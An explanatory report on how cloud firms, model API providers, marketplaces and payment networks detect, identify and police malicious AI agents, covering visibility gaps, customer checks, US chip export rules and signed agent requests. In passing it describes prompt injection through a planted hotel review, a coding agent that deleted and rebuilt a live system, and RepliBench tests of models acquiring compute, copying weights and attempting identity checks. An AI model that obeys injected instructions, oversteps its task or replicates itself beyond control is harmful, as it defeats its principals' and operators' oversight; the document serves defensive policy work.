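# Policing malicious AI agents on shared compute, model APIs and marketplaces

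## Who runs the infrastructure that agents use, and what each operator can see

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as running code or placing orders, with little step-by-step human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes this as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. Businesses use agents for coding, research and customer queries, and individuals use consumer products such as OpenClaw for open-ended errands.

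An agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, owns very little of what the agent works with. The model usually runs on another company's servers, the agent's program often runs on a rented computer, and the websites and banks it deals with belong to others. Whoever runs one of these shared services is an infrastructure operator. Operators have reason to look out for malicious agents, meaning agents that do serious unauthorized harm, whether because their user intends it, an attacker has hijacked them, or they do it unprompted. How well an operator can detect them depends on what it can see, and usually no operator sees all of an agent's activity.

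### What an agent needs from others

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It divides an agent's needs into computing hardware, a model with software to direct it, memory, and tools for reaching other systems. An agent also needs money, or a principal who pays its bills.

The model is the hardest of these to own. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, and that some designs need seventy-two or more. Most capable agents therefore rent access to a model. The agent's program, which can run on an ordinary laptop, sends text to a model API, a service that runs the model and bills by the token (a word or fragment of a word). Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce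 five million tokens a day, at a cost of about $75.

An agent's requests may pass through several companies before reaching the model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unsanctioned agents on company computers, lists the routes. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access directly, and cloud platforms resell it. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models from many providers through one connection. Other firms host open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and a business may add its own gateway. In most agent software, the user can switch routes by changing one setting. If the user chooses an aggregator, the company running the model may know only the aggregator as its customer.

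An agent then needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to act in its principal's name. Its tools may be software connections that other services offer to programs, or a web browser that it operates as a person would. Many users extend their agents with skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code distributed by marketplaces. Finally, the agent needs a service that accepts its requests.

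### One trip through every operator

Suppose a consultant asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. The agent's program runs on a machine rented from a cloud company. The company knows who pays for the machine, how much computing power it uses and which internet addresses it contacts. Encryption hides the content of most connections, and the company does not normally look inside a customer's machine.

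Each time the agent must make a decision, its program sends the model API the consultant's request and whatever the agent has just read. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the provider's view as a log of inputs, outputs, times, sessions and accounts. The provider does not see the agent arrive at the airline's website, but it receives the text of the airline's page because the agent sends it to the model.

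The agent compares fares using a skill that the consultant installed last month. The marketplace operator has the skill's code and can see which account published it, but can't see what the code does on the consultant's machine.

The airline sees requests from an internet address, a passenger's name and perhaps a login. It cannot see the consultant's instructions or tell which model chose the flight. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that internet addresses are poor evidence of which agent is calling, because they change and many users can share one. A login token is better evidence, but it works for only one service. The hotel has no standard way to learn that the agent asking for a room contacted the airline a minute earlier.

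Payment brings in several more operators. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) traces a consultant's purchase from an airline through Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by agents. The consultant approves the purchase, which produces signed mandates recording what was authorized. The agent submits the payment mandate to a credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, and gets back a payment token limited in scope, which a card network may help issue. The agent gives the token and the signed checkout mandate to the airline, the airline asks its payment processor to collect the money, and receipts travel back the same way. AP2's specification allows one company to fill several of these roles.

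The table gives the usual position for each party to the trip. Contracts and settings can change individual entries.

| Party | Identity | Prompts | Network traffic | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Account holder | Not normally | Addresses contacted and volume | Its own bill | No |
| Model API provider | Account behind each call, possibly a reseller's | Yes, where it keeps logs | Calls to the model only | Its own bill | Only what the agent passes to the model |
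| Skill marketplace | Publisher, sometimes the downloader | No | Downloads | Price of the skill, if any | Only through complaints |
| Airline and hotel | Guest's name and login | No | Requests to their own sites | Their own sale | The booking made, not the booking wanted |
| Wallet, card network and bank | Cardholder | No | Payment messages | Yes | Later, if the customer disputes the charge |
| The consultant | Own identity, rarely that of the other parties | Own request | Rarely | Card statement | Yes |

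Only the consultant is well placed to judge whether the agent booked the right trip. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) notes that an agent can hold valid authorization, pay an honest merchant correctly and still book nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. Neither the airline nor the card network would notice anything wrong. Both writers work for a company that proposes a system for settling such failures, so they have an interest in the problem looking large. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, also finds that signed mandates do not show whether the cart matched the person's request, and that they work only where a merchant has adopted them.

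Some of these limits on what operators can see are deliberate. AP2's *Privacy and Security* guidance keeps card data away from shopping agents. In Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's record of what a shopper authorized, each party receives only the data its task requires. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, notes that no single participant sees the full record. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal that nobody has yet deployed, goes further. In its example, a trip much like the consultant's, the airline and the hotel each verify facts about the traveller, such as an available budget, through separate cryptographic proofs. These measures protect honest travellers but leave each operator with less evidence when something goes wrong.

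### The gap between the model's logs and the victim's logs

Chocron and colleagues call the central difficulty the observability gap. The model provider has records of the calls and the account behind them, while the affected service has records of the harmful actions and the traffic, so neither can connect the calls to the harm on its own. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the link emerged only when the findings of two separate investigations were put together. The researchers concede that human attackers pose the same problem, but they treat agents as urgent because one person can run many at once, while each investigation across companies takes time and specialist staff.

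What each operator can see depends on where the agent runs. When a business runs agents in its own cloud account, it holds detailed records of each tool the agent used, but outsiders see almost nothing. Bollinger and colleagues note that when a software vendor builds an agent into its product, only the vendor can compare behaviour across all its clients. With a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the evidence is split between the user's machine, where the files and commands stay, and the model provider, where the reasoning happens.

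One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees called watching traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today" for agents that call a model hosted elsewhere, which seems too hopeful as a general rule. Bollinger and colleagues say that ordinary developers now generate so much of this traffic that volume alone means little, and *Detecting Shadow AI* finds the route to a model unreliable as the only signal because users can easily change it.

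The gap is widest when an agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's hardware, because no model provider or cloud company is there to keep a log. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis in which open-weight models modified to remove safeguards complied with 80 percent of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified versions. Their interviewees thought models on consumer hardware were too weak to be a near-term worry, but that could change quickly. Chan and colleagues suggest that reports from the businesses and people an agent deals with could partly fill the gap, since an airline, for example, still receives the requests of an agent that nobody else can observe.

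Operators that can see what agents do may choose not to record it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a shared facility for scientific computing that always records how many tokens each user consumes and how long each tool call takes, but keeps the text of prompts only for users who have agreed to it. Some model providers let business customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs entirely.

### Four sources of harm

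A malicious agent may be doing exactly what its user wants. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. The model provider is best placed to detect this kind of customer, because the instructions for all the attacks pass through its service, while each target sees only the attack on itself.

An attacker can hijack an honest user's agent, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a hotel review might tell the agent to forward the guest's passport details. The model provider can see both the user's request and the planted text, because they arrive in the same input. A business that logs its own agents closely can also see both. The hotel site could remove the review, but it would first have to recognise it as an attack.

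A rogue agent causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The organisation running the agent should notice first, because it knows the task and the limits it set. Of the other operators, the cloud company has the best chance of noticing if the agent starts renting machines or opening connections that its task does not require. Bollinger and colleagues caution about relying on the organisation, because its staff tend to review an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful.

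The remaining source is a malicious component that an innocent user installs, such as a fare-comparison skill that also copies passwords. The marketplace is the natural place to catch it, because it can inspect the package before anyone downloads it and withdraw it for everyone at once. The model provider may never see the harmful part if it is ordinary code that runs separately from the model. The cloud company may see only an unfamiliar connection.

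All of these can look to the airline like the same burst of odd requests. It can block the traffic without knowing the cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Closing the account suits a malicious customer, while a hijacked user needs a warning and a clean installation.

### The five steps of policing

The work of an operator that wants to keep malicious agents off its service falls into five steps:

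1. Admit: decide whom to serve, in some cases after a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is and sometimes who owns it.
2. Identify: establish which agent is making a request and for whom it acts.
3. Detect: look for signs of harm in the records available.
4. Act: slow the agent down, suspend it, or revoke its access by withdrawing a key, account, permission or package.
5. Correct mistakes: restore access to anyone the operator stopped wrongly, and learn from the error.

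Operators can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate agent, account or package that an operator flags as malicious, and a missed case is a malicious one that it lets through. If the model provider wrongly suspends the consultant's account halfway through booking the trip, the consultant is left with a flight but no hotel room. Stricter checks usually reduce missed cases but increase false positives. Where honest agents far outnumber malicious ones, even an accurate check can flag more honest agents than malicious ones.

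Attribution means identifying the agent, operator and principal behind an action, and it can be partial. Chocron and colleagues aim to find the account responsible for the model calls, which is enough to suspend that account but does not prove who was using it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it to act.

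### Chan and colleagues' three functions

Chan and colleagues provide the most useful overview of the tools these steps require. They define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make driving safer by changing the road instead of training the driver. They assign this infrastructure three functions.

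Attribution here covers linking actions and other information to agents, users or other actors. The tools are agent IDs, certification of an agent's properties, and identity binding, which ties an agent to a legal person. Identity binding doesn't have to make that person's name public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed. These tools help mainly with the steps of admitting and identifying agents.

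Infrastructure for shaping interactions includes agent channels, which separate agent traffic from human traffic so that a website could shut out agents during an incident and keep serving people. It also includes oversight layers, which let a person or another system intervene before an action goes through. For example, the consultant might get a request to approve the fare. Other infrastructure in this category lets agents communicate and make binding commitments.

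Detecting and remedying harm relies on incident reporting and on rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. A bank can reverse a fraudulent charge, but nobody can undo a physical injury, and Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users careless. This function covers harm done by agents, while the fifth step of policing also has to deal with harm done by the policing itself. Chan and colleagues touch on this when they ask what recourse should follow a mistaken certificate.

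Chan and colleagues offered the list in January 2025 as an incomplete set of research directions. Some of its items depend more than others on wide adoption. Oversight layers and rollbacks help even if few adopt them, but an agent ID is of little use until the airline, the hotel and the bank all recognise it. A model provider can monitor and close its own accounts without asking anyone, but it cannot learn what an account did at the airline unless the airline has a reason to report it and a way to identify the session.

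## Checking customers before they get compute or model access

An operator's first chance to keep out a malicious agent comes when someone opens an account. A cloud company or model API typically requires only an email address, a payment card and perhaps a phone number, and the customer can start within minutes. Know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering, require much more. Governments and AI companies have begun to apply parts of these checks to compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) and to the models themselves.

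These checks mainly address malicious customers. An honest customer whose agent goes rogue or is hijacked would normally pass, but the check still helps because the operator then knows whom to contact.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a company asks a cloud provider for several hundred AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt banking requirements to list what the provider might ask for. The provider would first request proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number, and the names of directors and senior managers. It would then check these against government registries, since a customer can easily make up a company.

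The provider would next collect the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each of the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or hold at least 25 percent of it. Shell companies make this step difficult even for banks. When Egan and Heim wrote, the US Treasury was about to start a register of beneficial owners. In March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider can't count on the register to confirm what an American customer tells it.

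Providers can also check how a customer pays. Egan and Heim suggest that if the source of a customer's money is unclear, the provider could demand an explanation and withdraw access if none comes. For small customers, this check relies mainly on the payment card, because a bank has already checked the cardholder. But a card is weak evidence of who is using the account, since it may be borrowed or stolen.

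The provider also screens the company and its owners against sanctions lists. The main American ones are the Treasury's list of blocked persons and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. This screening only finds people whom a government has already named, so it would not find a first-time fraudster who plans to run a malicious agent.

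The customer then states what it wants the compute for and whether it will rent any of it to others. Egan and Heim concede that providers will struggle to verify the answer. Many cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, and some sell "confidential" machines that they technically cannot inspect. Egan and Heim propose relying on what the provider already knows, such as how many chips the customer ordered, how the chips are connected and how long they run. These facts can help to distinguish training a model from running one, but are much less useful for telling whether an agent on the machine is booking flights or attacking a bank.

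Finally, the provider repeats parts of the check when circumstances change, such as when a customer orders far more compute than its stated project needs, or when a cluster rented for running a model starts to look like it is training a new one. Otherwise, a customer could pass with a modest and truthful application and then do something else.

### Egan and Heim's case for checking compute customers

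Egan and Heim described a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese organisations could still rent the same chips through the cloud. US cloud companies did not have to verify who their customers were before giving them advanced AI compute.

They did not want a ban on cloud access, which they thought would take business from American companies and push China to build its own supply. They argued for checks because a cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a chip seller cannot take a chip back or control its use once it has left the country. Renting therefore gives the government more precise control than it has over exports, provided that somebody knows who the customer is.

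To keep the burden low, Egan and Heim would apply the full check only to customers whose total purchased calculations exceed a threshold. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert this into calculations without inspecting anyone's data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which they cite as costing about $50 million. Only a handful of customers would have reached that level in 2023. The government would revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient.

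The record in banking is mixed. US regulators barely enforced the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers began splitting large sums into smaller ones. Egan and Heim expect the same with compute, where a customer could divide a large project among several providers so that none of them sees it cross the threshold. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but American antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that it cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

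Egan and Heim make a good case for checking customers who train very large models, but they explicitly leave aside compute used to run models, which is most of what agents need. They mention agents only in a footnote, where they imagine an AI system seeking more compute to copy itself, much as a computer worm spreads. Their remedy is to verify that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity. But a threshold set at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 would not bring such an agent to a provider's attention until it had grown enormous. Providers would have to check for a legal entity on much smaller accounts too.

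### The January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department proposed something closer to this in January 2024, in a draft rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The rule was based on two presidential orders, one that Donald Trump signed in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, and one on AI that Joe Biden signed in October 2023.

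The proposal would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to run a customer identification programme. They would have had to check whether each customer was foreign and, if so, verify the identities of the customer and its beneficial owners. They would have collected information including names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to reach the account. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks, and the department could have restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

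The identity checks would have applied to any amount of compute, including free trials, so this proposal is more relevant to agents than anything else in this section. A foreign customer renting one small server to run an agent would have had to prove who they were. The requirement would not have applied to American customers, and a foreign customer could have avoided it by convincingly posing as American.

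The department appears not to have issued a final rule. The comment period ended in April 2024, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remains in force, so the department could return to the identity checks without new legislation. US cloud companies must still obey sanctions law, but they decide how thoroughly to identify ordinary customers.

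### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The US government has instead extended customer checks through export controls. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made certain licences for exporting chips to China conditional on the recipient using rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued a much broader rule. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

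The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides more than a set amount of compute to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others.

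If an American company sells servers to a data centre in Norway, it must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this knowing your customer's customers. The data centre can answer only if it has asked the companies renting from it the same questions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one.

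If a data centre refuses or is unable to answer questions, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge under the export regulations already includes being aware that something is highly probable.

The duties continue after delivery. The seller must tell the buyer that a later change of use may need BIS's permission. If the Norwegian data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, the data centre itself needs a licence. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that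 data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

#### What 12 million means in chips

The threshold is 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP rates one chip's speed. It is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by two because each counts as two operations, and then by the number of bits in the numbers being processed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add as two, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

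The aggregate is the sum over all chips in a group. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. BIS has not published a conversion, but National Law Review gives the same number, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The table compares the threshold with the hardware an agent might use.

| Hardware | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
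| One H100 | 15,832 | 0.1% |
| One server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| Two such servers | 253,312 | 2.1% |
| One rack of 72 newer Nvidia B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 21.6% |
| 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | Just over 100% |

The threshold applies to the compute available to restricted companies, not the size of the data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s stays below the threshold if restricted companies can use only 700 of them. BIS adds together data centres that share resources or workloads over a network, so splitting the chips among such sites does not lower the total.

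The new rule also uses a different measure from the one Egan and Heim proposed: TPP measures how fast the chips can work, while their threshold would count the calculations performed. A customer that rents 700 H100s for three years stays below the new rule's threshold, although it could perform far more calculations than one that rents 800 for a week.

Lawyers describe the sum in different ways. National Law Review describes it as the combined access given to restricted companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute supplied to "a" restricted company and advises data centres to keep a running total for each customer group. If BIS combines the access of all restricted companies, a data centre needs to know who owns even its smallest customers to calculate the total.

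#### How little of this reaches agents

The rule applies to customers based on where their parent company has its headquarters, and only when they use a substantial computing cluster. An agent that ran its own frontier-capable model on sixteen H100s would use only about 2 percent of the threshold. An agent that called a model API from an ordinary rented server would need no advanced chips of its own. A criminal with a company in Canada could rent a thousand H100s and the rule would not apply, as long as no restricted company was behind the business or used its models.

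Another gap is that the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so by its terms it does not apply to chips installed in American data centres, as National Law Review points out. The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of those data centres.

The rule's legal footing is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. It adds that the bureau supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over such services. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now also maintains that a 2023 rule already required licences where a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

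Even so, the rule may incidentally help with policing agents. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects sellers to keep records of the data centres' customer checks, and Katten recommends that data centres obtain statements of intended use, ban unauthorized resale in their contracts, and reserve the right to audit and suspend customers. A data centre that builds these procedures to check for Chinese ownership could also use them on other customers. The rule does not require this, though, and a data centre that asks small customers for passports may lose them to a competitor.

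### Stronger models for verified users

Model providers can base the check on what a customer wants to do instead of how much compute they want. Anyone can then use the ordinary service after a light check, but only people who have verified their identity can use the riskier capabilities.

According to its help page on *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI has since April 2025 asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them access to some of its advanced models and features. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for one person to collect verified accounts. In February 2026 the company introduced *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for defensive work with fewer interruptions from safeguards.

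OpenAI divides access more strictly for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. It classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its own risk framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The generally available version refuses advanced cyber requests. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it plans to extend access, with less restrictive safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

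This approach has an advantage over a compute threshold. A person who wants to break into a company's network may need very little compute, but does need a capable model, which the provider withholds. It also spares most customers a thorough check, since a consultant whose agent books flights, for example, has no reason to ask for help with software exploits.

Verification works less well when the provider doesn't deal with the user directly. If an aggregator resells the model, the provider must either trust the aggregator's checks or not offer the stronger tier through it. Verified accounts also become more valuable to steal, and a stolen API key gives someone else the same access without any check. Verification doesn't make the agent itself safer either. An attacker who hijacks a verified security researcher's agent can use capabilities that ordinary accounts don't have. Providers therefore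 need to monitor the higher tiers more closely, even though users in those tiers have passed stricter checks.

### Whether an agent can pass the checks itself

Besides the people and companies that want to run agents, a rogue agent might itself try to become a customer, to obtain compute that its principal does not control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025).

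The researchers divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the files that make up the model), installing the copy on new compute, and keeping it running. They built 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in only 9 families.

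The models could start machines at cloud providers, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks and to set up copies that would reliably keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

This was encouraging evidence for operators that an identity check can stop an agent that a simple sign-up form cannot. But the evidence is old, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and much more capable models have replaced it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The tests were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and some involved identity checks for financial services. AISI thought models were still unlikely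 to complete the whole self-replication sequence undetected in the real world.

Counting one success in ten attempts is reasonable for an agent that can apply to many providers, because it needs only one to accept it. But nine failed applications leave records, and providers that shared them might recognise the tenth application. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information in the same way as a defence against customers who split their orders.

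An agent may not need to pass a check itself. If its principal has given it the password to a cloud account, it can rent more machines in the principal's name, and the provider sees an existing customer placing another order. A human accomplice could also open an account for it. A check at sign-up wouldn't prevent either, but a spending limit or a renewed check on unusual orders might help.

### Accounts that agents open, and agents that need no account

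While governments add checks for large customers, some operators are making it easier for agents to sign up. Cloudflare, which delivers websites and runs programs for their owners, introduced features in 2026 that let agents open accounts. The commercial reason is that an agent can then write a website for its principal and publish it straight away, without the principal having to fill in forms.

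Automatic sign-up is compatible with knowing the customer if each new account can be traced to a verified person or company. Egan and Heim's condition, that a legitimate legal entity should stand behind any compute, does not require a human to type in the details. But the operator then depends heavily on whoever did the verifying. If a payment company did it, the operator knows that a card will cover the bill but may know little about whether the cardholder asked for the account or what the agent will do with it. Automatic sign-up also removes the delay of filling in a form, so a malicious agent could go through many accounts quickly. An operator that offers it therefore needs limits on how many accounts one principal can have and how much a new account can spend. Checking that the agent acts for that principal is a separate problem, which cryptographic identity is meant to solve.

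Customer checks miss people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, because they don't need an account. The November 2026 rule does not help, since it concerns exports of advanced chips to data centres. BIS also used the rule to remove a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced models, part of a 2025 regulation it had already stopped enforcing. That control would have made little difference here, because it did not apply to openly published weights.

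A person with one gaming computer cannot run the largest open-weight models at a useful speed, and anyone who rents a bigger machine becomes a cloud customer again. But the weaker models that fit on a home computer are enough for some kinds of fraud and spam. An agent running on a home computer first encounters a service operator when it contacts a website, marketplace or bank, which has to judge it by its requests and any proof of identity it offers.

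## How an agent proves who runs it and whom it acts for

A website usually plays no part in checking who rented a visiting agent's machine or paid for its model. It has to decide from the request itself whether to show the agent a page, let it log in or sell it something. Knowing which company runs the agent and which person it acts for would help. Agents can already prove which company runs them, though few personal agents seem to do so. Proving which person an agent acts for is harder, and most schemes for doing so are still proposals.

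### Why a declared name or an IP address proves little

Web clients are unauthenticated by default, as Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains, so a website normally answers a request without verifying who sent it. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* notes that every browser has always identified itself in a line of text called the User-Agent header. But the sender writes that line, so a malicious agent can give the name of a popular browser or a well-known search engine, and the website cannot check the name from the header alone.

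An IP address is harder to fake, because the website's reply has to reach the sender. Chan and colleagues pointed out that it is still weak evidence. Cloudflare gives the example of an address that sends ten times as many requests as others, which might belong to an attacker or to a VPN that carries many people's traffic. A website that allows each visitor 10 requests a second might let the VPN's address send 100, but that limit is a guess about how many people share the address.

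Agents that run in the cloud make the guess less reliable. Thousands of customers of one assistant may reach a website from the same few addresses, and a malicious agent on a machine rented in the same data centre may look much like them. Websites also try to recognise returning visitors by details of their device and browsing history, but those signals are generally lost when an agent makes the visit, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

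### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that Cloudflare helps to write, replaces the declared name with a cryptographic signature. It applies HTTP Message Signatures, a more general method that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published in 2024 as RFC 9421.

Suppose the consultant's travel agent runs as a service on another company's servers. That company, the agent provider, generates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key on its servers and publishes the public key in a file at a standard location on its website. Only the private key can produce a signature, which anyone can then check with the public key.

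When the agent requests a page from the airline, the provider's software writes out the parts of the request that the signature will protect, adds some conditions, and signs the resulting text with the private key. It then sends the signature with the request. The table shows what the signed text might contain.

| Signed item | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Website addressed | The airline's domain name | Someone reusing the signature at the hotel's website |
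| Where to find the public key | The agent provider's domain name | Someone substituting another provider's name |
| Time of signing | 10:00:00 | Signatures with a false or missing date |
| Expiry | 10:01:00 | Someone reusing a copied signature later |
| Key identifier | A short code calculated from the public key | Confusion between the provider's several keys |
| Purpose | A tag naming Web Bot Auth | Someone reusing a signature made for another purpose |
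| Nonce (optional) | A random value used once | Someone reusing the signature within the minute |

The airline fetches the provider's public key or uses a saved copy. It rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against that text. If anybody has changed a signed item on the way, the texts differ and the check fails. The airline also compares the expiry with its own clock and, if it keeps a record of nonces, checks that this one isn't already there. Many websites leave all of this to Cloudflare or another company that handles their traffic.

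The signature protects only what it covers. Web Bot Auth requires it to cover the website's domain name, but not the page address or the contents of a form. Someone who copied the signature from a log could therefore attach it to a different request to the airline until 10:01, unless the airline tracked nonces. RFC 9421 lets the provider also sign the page address and a code calculated from the contents, which would be sensible for a purchase.

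### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone who controls the private key signed those items for that website within that period. Because the matching public key is on the provider's domain, the airline can also tell the provider's real agents from impostors using its name.

A Web Bot Auth signature shows who signed a request, but not whether the signer has good intentions. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, claimed too much when it wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way. The signature would prove only that Browserbase made the assertion. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) similarly argues that the new identity layer will let a website identify a visitor but won't establish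 whether the site should let it in.

It also doesn't show who is directing the agent. Lee observes in *The age of agents* that bots used to follow only their owners' instructions, but individual users now direct many of them. The signature on the consultant's request identifies the agent provider, and requests from all the provider's other customers may carry the same one. If a planted hotel review hijacks the agent and tells it to send a passport number elsewhere, the provider's software will sign that request too.

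Trust therefore has to come from what somebody knows about the key holder. Cloudflare gives verified status to bots and agents that identify themselves securely, behave as they claim to and don't commit abuse, and it recommends that most websites let them in. Its directory, BotBase, also lists badly behaved ones. Cloudflare says in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that it will withdraw verification from bots and agents that abuse trust. The directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update.

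Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts signatures as the right foundation but objects to this arrangement. To gain Cloudflare's approval, a developer must apply, meet its policies and generate a minimum volume of traffic, and the developer loses the entry if the traffic stops. The complaint is fair, because if the consultant wrote a private agent, it would probably never make enough requests to qualify, even if it signed them all perfectly. The airline could keep its own list of trusted keys, but a small hotel is unlikely to.

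Payment companies may also help merchants decide which agents to trust. Cloudflare and Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, which lets payment networks use Web Bot Auth so that merchants can recognise shopping agents, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Collaborates with Leading Payments Companies to Secure and Enable Agentic Commerce* (2025). A merchant that already relies on Visa to vouch for cards might also rely on it to vouch for agents.

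### Giving an agent limited authority

Even if the airline trusts the agent provider, it doesn't know whether the consultant asked for a flight. Delegation is meant to let the airline check this. In a delegation, a principal (here, the consultant) gives an agent verifiable permission to do specified things for a specified time.

Many organisations use much cruder methods. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9 percent of organisations treat their agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys. Others let agents use employees' credentials. 1Password, which sells password management, argues that delegation fails altogether when an agent works through a shared account, because the records name "the assistant" but not the person who gave the instruction.

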